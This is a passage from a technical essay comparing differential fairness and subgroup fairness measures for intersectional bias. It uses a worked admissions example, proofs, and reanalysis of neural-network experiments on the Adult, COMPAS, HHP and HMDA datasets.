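They judge that subgroup fairness meets the first criterion by design and the fifth because it penalises unequal outcomes. It can meet the second and third if the auditor lists all the relevant groups. It fails the fourth because it weights each group by size.

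Gohar and Cheng agree about the weight. They also warn more generally that researchers often limit the set of subgroups to make a measure easier to compute, and so risk repeating the gerrymandering they set out to prevent.

Foulds and colleagues also think that the false-positive version of subgroup fairness does too little to meet the fifth criterion, because it measures how reliable predictions are, not how benefits are distributed. A model can have equal false positive rates and still reproduce any injustice that shaped the labels. They accept comparing error rates where the harm comes from wrong predictions, as in face analysis.

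The fourth criterion is almost enough by itself to reject subgroup fairness, because anyone who accepts it will find it hard to defend multiplying a minority's shortfall by its share of the population. But the criterion doesn't specify how an auditor should measure a tiny minority's rate.

### The admissions table under subgroup fairness

The average admission rate at University X is 80.3%. Multiplying each subgroup's distance from it by the subgroup's share of applicants gives these scores:

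| Subgroup | Share of applicants | Distance from average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1, gender A | 12.4% | 12.8 points above | 0.016 |
| Race 1, gender B | 38.6% | 6.4 points above | 0.025 |
| Race 2, gender A | 37.6% | 7.3 points below | 0.027 |
| Race 2, gender B | 11.4% | 11.5 points below | 0.013 |

Over these four subgroups, γ is 0.027, the highest score, which belongs to race 2, gender A. The subgroup with the lowest admission rate has the lowest score.

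Multiplying a subgroup's score by the 700 applicants converts it to a number of places. At the average rate, race 2, gender A would have had 19 more admissions, and race 2, gender B would have had 9 more. An official who wants to know where the most places are missing should look first at race 2, gender A, the larger subgroup. Applicants care about their chance of getting in, which is lowest in race 2, gender B.

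The result also depends on which groups the auditor includes. Race 2 as a whole is 28 places short, so adding single-attribute groups raises γ to 0.041. Race 1 is 28 places over and has the same score, while each gender scores only 0.011. Foulds and colleagues allow single-attribute groups in their main paper but compute γ over full combinations only in their paper on Bayesian modelling. An auditor would therefore get 0.041 or 0.027 for the same admissions office, depending on which paper they followed.

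### Four differences, changed one at a time

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* puts differential fairness in a category of ratio-based measures, separate from measures that use differences. That is only one of four ways in which γ and ε differ. The admissions table makes it possible to go from one to the other in single steps:

| Measure | Subgroup or pair that determines it | Value |
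|---|---|---|
| γ over the four subgroups | Race 2, gender A | 0.027 |
| Remove the size weight | Race 1, gender A | 0.128 |
| Compare highest with lowest, not with the average | Race 1, gender A and race 2, gender B | 0.244 |
| Take the logarithm of the ratio, not the difference | The same pair | 0.303 |
| Count refusals as well as admissions | The same pair | 1.511 |

Without the size weight, the subgroup with the highest admission rate has the largest gap, at 12.8 points above the average. The subgroup with the lowest rate comes second, at 11.5 points below. Distance from the average ignores direction, so an auditor who removed the weight to protect minorities would also have to check the sign of each gap.

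Changing the reference point solves this, because a comparison of extremes always includes the subgroup with the lowest rate. But we can't tell from ε alone whether the lowest rate is unusually low or the highest unusually high. We can find out by splitting ε at the average. The average refusal rate is 19.7%, so the best-off subgroup's rate is lower by a factor of 2.86 and the worst-off subgroup's is higher by a factor of 1.59. The logarithms of these factors, 1.050 and 0.461, add up to an ε of 1.511. About 70% of ε therefore comes from the low refusal rate for applicants of race 1 and gender A, which is based on six refusals.

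For a single outcome, the subgroups with the highest and lowest rates are the most unequal pair whether disparity is measured as a ratio or a difference. But the choice of measure affects how bad that disparity looks compared with others. A university that admitted 24.9% of one subgroup and 0.5% of another would have the same 24.4-point gap as University X, but its ratio would be about 50 instead of 1.354.

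When subgroups are compared with the average admission rate, the choice between percentage points and logarithms can change which subgroup is farthest from the average. In logarithms, race 2, gender B is farther from the average (0.155 below) than race 1, gender A (0.148 above). In percentage points, race 1, gender A is farther.

The last step has by far the largest effect. Counting refusals multiplies the value by five, even though no one is treated differently. γ would be the same for either outcome.

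### From all attributes to fewer

Differential fairness meets the third criterion automatically. If a system is ε-differentially fair across all combinations of gender, race and nationality, it is also ε-differentially fair across gender alone, race alone, or any pair of them. Foulds and colleagues prove this as follows:

1. Pick an outcome. The rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for all the subgroups of women.
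2. A weighted average can't be higher than the highest rate that goes into it, or lower than the lowest.
3. So the highest rate among the broader groups is at most the highest among the subgroups, and the lowest is at least the lowest among the subgroups.
4. The logarithm of the highest rate minus the logarithm of the lowest therefore can't grow when an attribute is dropped.
5. This is true of every outcome, so it is true of ε.

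At University X, ε is 0.867 for race and 0.233 for gender, both below 1.511. The theorem holds despite the Simpson's reversal, because step 2 doesn't depend on how applicants are spread across the subgroups. An auditor therefore needs to check only the full combinations to get a guarantee for the much longer list of broader groups.

Subgroup fairness does not have this property. At University X, γ is 0.041 for race but 0.027 for the combinations of race and gender, only because γ weights each gap by the group's size. Step 2 also applies to percentage-point gaps. Without the weight, the largest distance from the average is 12.8 points for the four subgroups, 8.3 points for the races and 2.3 points for the genders.

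The converse of the theorem is false, so a low ε for race and for gender separately does not guarantee a low ε for their combinations. In the gerrymandered classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, ε is zero for race and zero for gender. It is infinite for the combinations, because ε is calculated from ratios of acceptance rates, and the rate for Black women and white men is zero.

### A small ε forces a small γ

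The two measures' results are related. Let *p* be the average rate of some outcome, *a* the rate for one group, and α that group's share of the population.

1. Under ε-differential fairness, *a* is at most e<sup>ε</sup> times the lowest subgroup rate. The lowest rate is at most *p*, so *a* ≤ e<sup>ε</sup>*p*.
2. In the same way, *a* is at least e<sup>−ε</sup> times the highest rate, which is at least *p*, so *a* ≥ e<sup>−ε</sup>*p*.
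3. The group's rate can therefore be above the average by at most (e<sup>ε</sup> − 1)*p*, and below it by at most (1 − e<sup>−ε</sup>)*p*, which is smaller.
4. Multiplying by the group's share gives α|*a* − *p*| ≤ α(e<sup>ε</sup> − 1)*p*.

This limit holds for every group, so γ is at most the largest value of the right-hand side. If ε is 0.1 and the average admission rate is 80%, no group's rate can be more than 8.4 points from the average. The same inequality applies to refusals, which average 20%, and this tightens the limit to 2.1 points, so a group that makes up a tenth of the population can't score above 0.0021.

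The bound is loose when ε is large. With the admissions figure of 0.303, it allows a score of up to 0.107 for race 2, gender A at University X, about four times the actual 0.027.

A small γ does not guarantee a small ε, for two reasons. First, γ weights each group's gap by the group's size, so a system can refuse everyone in a group that makes up 1% of the population and still have a γ below 0.01, while ε is infinite. Second, even without the weight, γ depends on the difference between rates and ε on their ratio. Suppose two groups of equal size get an outcome at rates of 2% and 0.1%. Each is less than a percentage point from the average, and γ is 0.005, but one group is 20 times as likely to get the outcome, so ε is 3.0.

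A small γ limits ε if every subgroup is large and no outcome is rare. For example, if γ is 0.005, every subgroup is at least 10% of the population, and the rarer outcome has an average rate of 20%, then each subgroup's rate for that outcome must be between 15% and 25%, so ε is at most 0.51. But if the smallest subgroup is only 2% of the population, its rate can differ from the average by up to 25 percentage points. The rate could then be zero, so ε would have no upper limit.

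Passing a strict ε test is therefore the stronger result, but it takes more data to establish. Foulds and colleagues prove a generalisation theorem like the one for subgroup fairness, but its error bound depends on the number of people in each subgroup, not in the whole dataset. The bound also applies to the rates, while ε depends on their logarithms, which change sharply when a rate is near zero. If the true refusal rate for race 1, gender A were 3% instead of 6.9%, ε would be 2.34.

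Foulds and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of removing the weight but think it is worth accepting, because they want a closer look at two or three attributes, whereas Kearns and colleagues wanted to stop an adversary from targeting any conceivable subgroup. Two or three attributes usually give between 4 and 32 subgroups, few enough that an auditor can often collect enough data on each.

### What the ratio guarantees about utility and privacy

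Foulds and colleagues chose a ratio, instead of merely removing the size weight from γ, because it gives two further guarantees.

The utility guarantee limits how much more one subgroup can expect to gain than another. It assumes that each outcome has a non-negative value that is the same for everyone. A subgroup's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability for that subgroup. Since every probability for one subgroup is at most e<sup>ε</sup> times the corresponding probability for another, its expected utility is also at most e<sup>ε</sup> times the other's. If ε is log 3, for example, white men could expect at most three times as much benefit from a loan system as white women.

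At University X the limit is a factor of 4.53. If admission is worth 1 and refusal 0, the best-off subgroup's expected benefit is only 1.354 times the worst-off subgroup's. If refusal instead counts as a harm of 1 and admission as 0, the worst-off subgroup's expected harm is 4.53 times the best-off subgroup's. Whether 0.303 or 1.511 (the natural logarithms of these ratios) better describes the disparity depends on whether a refusal is a missed benefit or a harm. A university rejection could be either, while a fraud flag is plainly a harm.

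The privacy guarantee limits what someone can learn about a person's protected attributes from the decision alone. Foulds and colleagues consider a company that receives the decisions but not the personal data, and might discriminate if it could guess who belongs to which group. By Bayes' rule, learning the outcome multiplies the odds that a person belongs to one subgroup rather than another by the ratio of the two subgroups' rates for that outcome, and this ratio is at most e<sup>ε</sup>.

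In the admissions table, the odds that an applicant is of race 2 and gender B rather than race 1 and gender A are 80 to 87, or 0.92, before the decision. Among refused applicants, the odds are 25 to 6, or 4.17, an increase by a factor of 4.53. Admission changes the odds much less, lowering them to 55 to 81, or 0.68.

Differential privacy compares databases that differ in one record, and only a randomised procedure can satisfy it. Differential fairness compares subgroups and counts the variation among applicants as randomness, so a fixed rule such as a test-score cutoff can satisfy it. Its privacy guarantee holds only if the observer's prior beliefs are among the distributions the auditor considered. Both guarantees cover only the direct effects of an idealised system. The journal version of the paper, *Differential Fairness*, warns of a gap between those effects and what happens when an organisation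 uses the system.

### Departments and a theorem that fails

A difference in admission rates can arise without discrimination. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted men to its graduate programmes at a higher rate than women, but more than half of the departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had applied more often than men to the selective departments. The department is a confounder, a variable related to both the group and the outcome.

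For such cases, Foulds and colleagues define differential fairness with confounders. The auditor calculates ε separately within each department and reports the largest value, which comes from the most unequal department.

In the admissions table, race takes the place of department. Comparing the genders gives an ε of 0.659 within race 1 and 0.146 within race 2, with gender A ahead in both. The overall comparison gives 0.233, with gender B ahead. Since ε has no sign, it doesn't show which gender is ahead, and an auditor has to look at the rates to see the reversal.

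Foulds and colleagues state as a theorem that a system ε-differentially fair within every department is also ε-differentially fair overall, even when there is a Simpson's reversal. *Differential Fairness* repeats it. The theorem is false. In a simple counterexample, one department admits 80% of its applicants and another admits 20%, with no difference between men and women in either, so ε is zero within each. Three-quarters of the men apply to the first department and three-quarters of the women to the second. Overall, the university admits 65% of men and 35% of women, which gives an ε of 0.619.

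The proof wrongly divides two sums term by term. A group's overall rate is an average over departments, weighted by where its members apply, and men and women have different weights. The claim holds if both groups apply to the departments in the same proportions, but then the department isn't a confounder and the adjustment is unnecessary.

The theorem about dropping attributes still holds because it also accounts for differences between departments. If the auditor treats department as an attribute, the comparison includes the 80% and 20% rates. Their ratio of 4 gives an ε of 1.386, which is above 0.619.

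A university that passes the test in every department has therefore shown nothing about its overall rates, and the utility and privacy guarantees don't apply to those rates. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) uses Berkeley to show that overall parity and parity within departments can lead to very different conclusions. Someone has to decide which of the two matters, and reporting both lets readers see that decision.

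### How much unfairness the algorithm adds

A model trained on unequal data will usually make unequal predictions. To measure how much inequality the model adds, Foulds and colleagues calculate ε for the outcomes in the data (ε₁) and for the model's decisions (ε₂). The difference, ε₂ − ε₁, measures bias amplification. If University X trained a model on its past decisions and the model had an ε of 1.7, the amplification would be 0.189, meaning the largest ratio between two subgroups would be 1.21 times as large as in the data.

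They describe this as the more politically conservative measure, because it counts only the inequality that the system adds to what is already in the data. ε itself suits people who think most of the inequality in the data is unjust. When it is unclear how much of that inequality is unjust, they suggest informally treating this measure as a lower bound on the system's unfairness and ε as an upper bound.

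Amplification compares the largest ratio between subgroups in the data with the largest in the model's decisions, and the two ratios may involve different subgroups. If a model swapped the admission rates of the best-off and worst-off subgroups, ε would stay at 1.511 and amplification would be zero. A model could also give very different rates to two subgroups that had equal rates in the data, and amplification would not be positive as long as no ratio exceeded the largest one in the data.

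### The objection that equal rates ignore legitimate differences

Since ε is zero only when every subgroup has the same rates, the objections to statistical parity also apply to differential fairness. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt called parity "seriously flawed" in a 2016 blog post, *approaching fairness*. He imagined a luxury hotel chain that shows a promotion to equal shares of white and Black people, but chooses wealthy white people who are likely to visit and less affluent Black people who are unlikely to. This satisfies parity, and ε would be zero.

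A more technical objection is the problem of infra-marginality, which Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain with loans in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. Even if a lender holds minority and white borrowers to the same standard, their repayment rates can differ because the two groups have different distributions of risk. A higher repayment rate among minority borrowers therefore does not by itself show that the lender held them to a higher standard. Analysing 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, the researchers found that this problem can produce misleading results.

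*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) applies the same reasoning to fairness measures for algorithms. Applying the same risk threshold to everyone generally does not equalise rates between groups whose risks differ.

A hiring example from Foulds and colleagues shows where the two sides disagree. Test scores average 10 in one group and 12 in the other, both with a standard deviation of 1. The employer hires everyone who scores at least 10.5, which is 31% of the first group and 93% of the second. Members of the first group are about ten times as likely to be turned down, and ε is 2.337. On the infra-marginality view, the employer has treated everyone alike. Foulds and colleagues find the result clearly unsatisfactory because they presume that the groups are about equally capable of doing the job.

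To hire 93% of both groups, the employer would have to lower the first group's cutoff to 8.5. An applicant from that group with a score of 9 would then get a job, while one from the other group with a score of 10 would not. This is the right result if the test understates the first group's ability by two points, but it is unfair to the second applicant if the test is accurate. Because ε is 2.337 in both cases, it can't be used to determine whether lowering the cutoff is fair.

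Foulds and Pan, in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, reply that the objection rests on the assumptions that a risk score captures what a person deserves and that groups differ in risk for legitimate reasons. Both can be wrong. For example, if the police unfairly arrest members of one group more often, and past imprisonment raises risk scores, the difference in risk results from unfairness.

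The labels that a model learns from can also be biased. Foulds and Pan cite a program that St George's Medical Hospital developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s to screen applicants to its medical school. Its developers adjusted it until its scores were more than 90% correlated with the selection panel's, so it reproduced the panel's practice of giving women and racial minorities a lower chance of an interview.

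They concede that equalising rates makes selection more meritocratic only if the cause of the disparity is unfair, and less so if the cause is legitimate. In response to the hotel example, they say that no single measure can rule out every kind of bad behaviour and that developers should check for such behaviour separately.

When the cause of the disparity is unknown, Foulds and Pan put the burden of proof on those who would leave it alone. They note that US employment law, as of 2020, required employers to justify a disparity once a plaintiff had demonstrated it. They also argue that wrongly keeping an unfair disparity does more harm than wrongly removing a legitimate one, because the disadvantaged group usually has fewer resources to absorb a loss than the advantaged group. Intervening therefore does less expected harm, they argue, if the disparity is at least as likely to be unfair as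 not.

That argument assumes that the intervention reduces accuracy only slightly, as they say. It also assumes that the subgroup with the lower rate is the disadvantaged one in society, which ε doesn't measure. They acknowledge that measures like differential fairness usually reduce the gap between the most and least advantaged groups, so they may not help groups that are disadvantaged but not the most disadvantaged, and could even harm them.

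Their guidelines are accordingly narrower than a general defence of equal rates:

| Situation | What Foulds and Pan recommend |
|---|---|
| Known, legitimate differences between groups | Test whether every group faces the same threshold |
| Known confounders | Differential fairness with confounders, or causal methods |
| The harm comes from prediction errors | Equal error rates |
| Strong evidence that most of the disparity is unfair | Strict equality of rates, even at a substantial cost in accuracy |
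| Reasonable suspicion of unfairness, no sign of a legitimate cause | Reduce the disparity, with little loss of accuracy |
| No loss of accuracy is acceptable | Penalise only bias amplification |

For developers who need to keep a model accurate, they suggest training versions with different penalty strengths and choosing the fairest one that keeps at least 95% of the original accuracy.

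## Census income and COMPAS: training a model to reduce each measure

A developer who finds a large ε or γ can retrain the model with a penalty on that measure. Foulds and colleagues tried this with small neural networks on two datasets. They trained one network with a penalty on ε, one with a penalty on γ, and one with neither.

One dataset was the Adult census data on who earns over $50,000, with race, gender and nationality (US or other) as protected attributes. The other was the COMPAS dataset, which covers about 7,200 people, with race and gender as protected attributes. It is named after a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The researchers trained their own networks to predict reoffending and didn't test the commercial program.

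### Adding a penalty to the prediction loss

Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to lower its loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. Foulds and colleagues added a second term, so that the network minimises

prediction loss + λ × max(0, ε − ε₁).

The penalty is zero once ε falls to the target ε₁, and the weight λ sets how much fairness counts relative to accuracy. The researchers tried three targets. A target of 0 penalises any difference in rates, 0.2231 (−log 0.8) corresponds to the four-fifths rule, and the ε of the data penalises only bias amplification. For subgroup fairness they replaced ε with γ, but had no simple way to translate the four-fifths rule into a value of γ. They switched the penalty off for the first 50 training steps because the networks converged better when trained on prediction alone first.

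At each step, the ε penalty depends only on the subgroups with the highest and lowest rates. If those rates are 30% and 6%, raising the lower one by a percentage point cuts ε by 0.15. Lowering the higher one by a point cuts ε by 0.03, even though this only makes the best-off subgroup worse off. Subgroup size doesn't affect this penalty. The γ penalty depends only on the group with the highest score, which is rarely a small minority.

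This kind of training can't use yes-or-no decisions. A network produces a probability, and the decision is "yes" if the probability is above 50%. A small change to the parameters usually flips no decisions, so the rates stay the same and give the training algorithm no direction for improvement. Foulds and colleagues therefore added up the predicted probabilities in each subgroup (soft counts) instead of counting the "yes" decisions (hard counts). Ten people with a probability of 40% each give a soft count of 4 and a hard count of 0. The researchers also added a small constant to every count so that a count of zero couldn't make ε infinite.

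### Results with predicted probabilities

With a target of zero and soft counts, the results were as follows:

| Dataset | Penalty | Accuracy | ε | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 0.839 | 1.646 | 0.041 |
| Adult | On ε | 0.811 | 0.428 | 0.006 |
| Adult | On γ | 0.835 | 1.334 | 0.026 |
| COMPAS | None | 0.700 | 0.773 | 0.035 |
| COMPAS | On ε | 0.686 | 0.180 | 0.006 |
| COMPAS | On γ | 0.690 | 0.404 | 0.007 |

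On Adult, the ordinary network gave one subgroup an average probability of high income 5.2 times that of another. The ε penalty reduced this ratio to 1.5 and the γ penalty to 3.8. On both datasets, the network with the ε penalty also had a lower γ than the network with the γ penalty.

On Adult, the ε penalty erased about a third of the ordinary network's improvement over always predicting a low income, though Foulds and colleagues call the loss in accuracy modest. About 76% of the people in the data earn $50,000 or less, so a model that always predicts a low income is right 76% of the time. The ordinary network was about 8 points more accurate than that, and the penalty lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points.

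The F1 score fell further, from 0.602 to 0.470. It balances how many high earners a model finds against how often its high-earner labels are right. Together with accuracy, it determines the share of people whom a model correctly labels as high earners:

F1 × error rate / (2 × (1 − F1)).

By this calculation, the ordinary network correctly labelled 12.2% of everyone as high earners, compared with 10.1% with the γ penalty and 8.4% with the ε penalty. The ε penalty therefore reduced the number of correct high-earner labels by almost a third. On COMPAS, F1 hardly changed.

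Penalising only bias amplification reduced it much more on COMPAS than on Adult. On Adult, amplification fell from 0.266 to 0.249, so the network still added almost as much inequality as before. On COMPAS, it fell from 0.233 to −0.130, so the predictions were less unequal than the data. Accuracy on COMPAS dropped by less than a point.

### From probabilities to decisions

An applicant gets a decision, not a probability. Foulds and colleagues also calculated both measures from hard counts for the same networks:

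| Dataset | Penalty | ε | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 2.115 | 0.040 |
| Adult | On ε | 1.602 | 0.003 |
| Adult | On γ | 1.843 | 0.017 |
| COMPAS | None | 0.897 | 0.062 |
| COMPAS | On ε | 0.207 | 0.015 |
| COMPAS | On γ | 0.825 | 0.017 |

On Adult, the ε penalty reduced ε by 74% in soft counts but only 24% in hard counts, and the best-off subgroup was still about five times as likely as the worst-off to get a high-income label. On COMPAS, the ε penalty reduced ε by 77% by either count, while the γ penalty reduced it by 48% in soft counts but only 8% in hard counts.

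Even the COMPAS result depended on the target. With the four-fifths target of 0.2231, the network reached an ε of 0.281 measured with soft counts but 0.671 with hard counts. An ε of 0.671 means that one subgroup got some outcome about half as often as another, although the target was at least 80% as often.

Soft and hard counts can disagree because soft counts use the predicted probabilities and hard counts use the predicted labels. Suppose a network gives 20 of 100 people in one subgroup a 60% probability of high income and the other 80 a 10% probability. In a second subgroup of 100, it gives 10 people a 65% probability and the other 90 a 15% probability. The soft rate is 20% in both subgroups, so ε is zero. But the network labels 20 people in the first subgroup and 10 in the second as high earners, so ε is 0.69 with hard counts.

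*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proves that the gap in decisions between two groups can be 100 percentage points while the gap in average probability is close to zero. This happens when everyone in one group is just below the cutoff and everyone in the other is just above it. Multiplying the gap in average probability by a constant can't correct the mismatch, because two groups well above the cutoff can have different probabilities and identical decisions.

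This probably explains why Adult and COMPAS differ. Most people in Adult probably have predicted probabilities far below the 50% cutoff, so training can raise the average in the worst-off subgroup from, say, 5% to 12% without anyone crossing it. Nearly half the people in COMPAS reoffended, so more predictions lie near the cutoff and a similar shift changes more decisions.

The reductions in γ persisted on both datasets, partly because a network that labels few people as high earners produces only small percentage-point gaps, even when the ratios are large.

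*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also tests a remedy. Before adding up the probabilities, its training method passes each one through a steep S-shaped curve centred on the 50% cutoff, so that probabilities clearly above the cutoff count as almost 1 and those clearly below it as almost 0. The experiments penalised gaps between each subgroup and everyone else in how often the model recognised people with a positive true label. On Adult, among models with equally small gaps in decisions, removing the curve raised log loss, which measures how far probabilities are from the true labels, by about 0.14. That is a large increase, given that the full method's log loss was 0.383 when it had halved the gaps. It suggests that the networks of Foulds and colleagues could have made fairer decisions for the same loss of accuracy, but this is a guess, because the experiments trained on neither ε nor γ.

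### Unequal penalty weights

Foulds and colleagues proposed ε, and the comparison favours it. That alone is no reason to doubt the numbers, but some of their choices put γ at a disadvantage. They tried several penalty weights on held-out data and chose 0.1 for ε and 1.0 for γ. For the ordinary network on Adult, the γ penalty would still be the smaller of the two, at 1.0 × 0.041 = 0.041 compared with 0.1 × 1.646 = 0.165 for ε. Eliminating γ altogether could lower the objective by only 0.041, so the penalty did little to favour a fairer network over a more accurate one.

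This also explains how a network trained to reduce γ could end up with a higher γ than one trained to reduce ε. Training with the ε penalty produced a network with a γ of 0.006. Training with the γ penalty only reduced γ to 0.026 because, at the weight used, reducing it further would have increased the total training loss.

The 2023 journal version, *Differential Fairness*, repeats the comparison with a clearer rule for choosing the weight. For each measure, the researchers chose the weight that gave the fairest model by that measure while losing at most 5% of the ordinary model's accuracy. The γ weights were between 31 and 111 times as large as the ε weights. They also added two larger datasets. HHP has records on about 171,000 patients, and the model predicts whether an index of mortality risk is above zero, with age and gender as protected attributes. HMDA covers 2.33 million US mortgage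 applications, with race, ethnicity and gender as protected attributes.

HMDA was too large to process at once, so the networks trained on small batches. A batch may contain nobody from the smallest subgroups, which would make the penalty useless. The researchers therefore kept running totals for every subgroup and blended in the counts from each new batch.

These are the soft-count results on held-out test data with a target of zero:

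| Dataset | ε, no penalty | ε, penalty on ε | ε, penalty on γ | γ, no penalty | γ, penalty on ε | γ, penalty on γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.249 | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Adult | 1.591 | 0.305 | 0.733 | 0.042 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| HHP | 1.791 | 0.210 | 1.164 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| HMDA | 0.673 | 0.240 | 0.436 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The ε penalty gave the lower ε on all four datasets. The γ penalty gave the lower γ on Adult and HMDA, and the ε penalty did so only on HHP. On COMPAS the two networks tied on γ and were nearly equal on ε. The earlier finding that the ε penalty is better even at reducing γ was therefore largely a result of the weights. It remained true on all four datasets that reducing ε also reduced γ substantially, while reducing γ often left a large ε.

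Neither penalty is clearly better for accuracy. The ε penalty lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on HMDA, 3.6 on Adult and 0 on COMPAS, compared with 1.2, 3.3 and 1.1 points for the γ penalty. The COMPAS test set had only about 1,440 people, so chance alone could move each accuracy figure there by about 1.2 points. The results tables in both papers give a single figure per model with no margin of error. In the original Adult experiment, the stricter target of 0 produced a higher soft-count ε than the target of 0.2231 (0.428 against 0.379), a sign that training isn't perfectly consistent.

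The 5% allowance is close to what Foulds and Pan recommend to developers, and on Adult it permits a large drop in the share of all people correctly labelled as high earners. By the formula above, that share was 12.7% with the ordinary network, 7.3% with the γ penalty, and 6.3% with the ε penalty, about half the original.

The journal version also tests picking one subgroup in advance, such as Black women on COMPAS, and penalising only the ratio between its rate and everyone else's. This reduced ε much less, from 0.743 to 0.630 on COMPAS and from 1.591 to 1.362 on Adult.

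### Large groups, small groups and the Gini coefficient

Foulds and colleagues calculated a separate ε and γ for each group in COMPAS and plotted them against the group's size. The ε penalty improved both measures for groups of every size, but the γ penalty did not improve small groups' γ scores. In the journal version, the γ penalty made very small groups' scores worse (higher) on both measures.

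This is unsurprising because a network treats people with similar features similarly, so an adjustment that helps a large group can widen a small group's gap. The wider gap adds almost nothing to γ, so the penalty does little to reverse it. With the γ penalty, a single-attribute group had the highest γ score on all four datasets. With the ε penalty, an intersectional subgroup always determined ε, as the theorem on subsets of attributes guarantees.

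The researchers also measured how evenly the scores are spread across the population. They gave each person the score of their subgroup and calculated the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. For the labels in the data, the results were:

| Dataset | Gini coefficient of ε scores | Gini coefficient of γ scores |
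|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.151 | 0.376 |
| Adult | 0.099 | 0.256 |
| HHP | 0.113 | 0.311 |
| HMDA | 0.073 | 0.423 |

The figures for a simple model trained on each dataset were similar. Foulds and colleagues conclude that ε accounts for unfairness more equitably across groups, presumably because it includes minorities.

But ε could hardly have lost this comparison:

1. A subgroup's own ε is the largest logarithm of the ratio between its rate and any other subgroup's.
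2. For the outcome that determines the overall ε, the logarithms of all the rates lie between a lowest and a highest value that are ε apart.
3. Each subgroup is therefore at least ε/2 from one end, so every score is between ε/2 and ε.
4. If no score is more than twice any other, the Gini coefficient can't exceed 0.172, whatever the data.

Scores for γ have no such floor and can be close to zero for a subgroup that is near the average or very small. The Gini comparison therefore mostly reflects the difference between the two formulas, and the scores by group size are better evidence of which subgroups the training helped.

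### When adding an attribute lowers γ

Foulds and colleagues also calculated both measures for different sets of protected attributes. On COMPAS, ε rose from 0.926 for gender alone to 1.316 for race and gender together. γ fell, as it does at University X, and the same thing happened once in each of the other datasets:

| Dataset | Attributes | γ | With one more attribute | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
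| COMPAS | Gender | 0.0656 | Race and gender | 0.0604 |
| Adult | Gender | 0.0434 | Gender and nationality | 0.0431 |
| HHP | Age | 0.0469 | Age and gender | 0.0241 |
| HMDA | Race and ethnicity | 0.0167 | Race, ethnicity and gender | 0.0163 |

The effect is clearest on HHP, where splitting each age band by gender roughly halves the size of the groups and lowers γ by nearly half, without changing how anyone fares. On Adult, γ barely drops because most people in the data are US nationals, so splitting by nationality leaves the largest groups almost intact.

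The drops disappear if γ also covers the broader groups. An auditor who looks at race and gender on COMPAS would then check women, men and each race as well as the combinations, and γ would be at least 0.0656. Adding an attribute would only add groups to the list, so the highest score couldn't fall.

Adding the broader groups to the penalty might not change much on Adult. In 2025, Kim and colleagues trained networks on this dataset using four yes-or-no attributes, which give 16 subgroups. One method reduced disparities for single attributes only, another reduced the largest weighted gap among the 16 subgroups, and their own method addressed both. All three did about equally well on single-attribute and subgroup fairness. Kearns and colleagues had found single-attribute training considerably worse on Adult, but they compared false positive rates, used about 2,000 records and allowed far more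 groups.

### The algorithm, the data and later experiments

Foulds and colleagues used the same kind of network and the same training method for both penalties, instead of reducing γ with Kearns and colleagues' game between a Learner and an Auditor. They say their method is simpler and faster for deep networks. This is the right design for isolating the effect of the measure, but the results don't show how well the original algorithm would have done.

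The datasets are a more serious limitation. *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) lists Adult and COMPAS among the highly publicised controversies over historically discriminatory data. *Differential Fairness* acknowledges that using COMPAS or HMDA for fairness research is contested because of biases in criminal justice and finance. It presents its results as an illustration of how the measures differ, not as an endorsement of automated decisions in these areas.

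Biased labels also make the accuracy figures hard to interpret, since a network whose predictions differ from those labels loses accuracy but isn't necessarily more wrong about people. A drop of a few points is therefore a weaker argument against a fairness penalty, but nobody can tell from these datasets how much useful accuracy was lost.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained the same model on both measures. Kim and colleagues included a penalty on γ but not one on ε. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* trains on the false-positive version of γ and leaves out ratio-based measures because its solver needs linear constraints. However, for two given subgroups and a fixed ε, requiring one rate to be at most e<sup>ε</sup> times the other is a linear constraint on the model's decisions. Searching for the worst pair is harder, because each rate is then one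 unknown count divided by another. The best evidence on the two penalties is still the 2023 comparison, which reports only soft counts, so it is unclear whether its large reductions in ε on Adult would also appear in actual decisions.

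## Known types of bias and medical records: which disparities each measure picks up

Nobody knows how much of the disparity in the Adult or COMPAS data comes from race, how much from gender, and how much from the combination of the two. Kanubala and Valera avoided this problem in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (AIES 2025) by simulating loan decisions with a known type of bias. They tested whether the usual measures detect discrimination that arises only from a combination of attributes, which is how legal scholars tend to define intersectional discrimination.

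### Additive, interaction-only and combined bias

Bias is additive if each attribute has its own effect and the effects add up. Roy and colleagues give the example of a minimum height for security jobs, which excludes more women than men and more people from countries where the average height is low. Women from those countries are therefore excluded most often. In intersectional discrimination, the grounds can't be separated. Their example is a ban on headscarves for kindergarten teachers, which specifically affects religious Muslim women.

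Kanubala and Valera quantify this distinction with an interaction effect, which is the rate for Black women, minus the rate for white women, minus the rate for Black men, plus the rate for white men. It is zero if the effects of race and gender simply add up. Interaction-only bias has a nonzero interaction effect but no overall gap between women and men or between Black and white people. Combined bias, which they call compounded, has a nonzero interaction effect and both gaps.

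These invented approval rates show each type in a population with four equally large subgroups:

| Type of bias | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 0 |
| Interaction-only, as defined | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | +40 points |
| Interaction-only, as simulated | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| Combined | 60% | 50% | 50% | 30% | −10 points |

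In the first row, being a woman subtracts 10 points, being Black subtracts 10, and being both subtracts 20. In the last row, Black women lose another 10 points.

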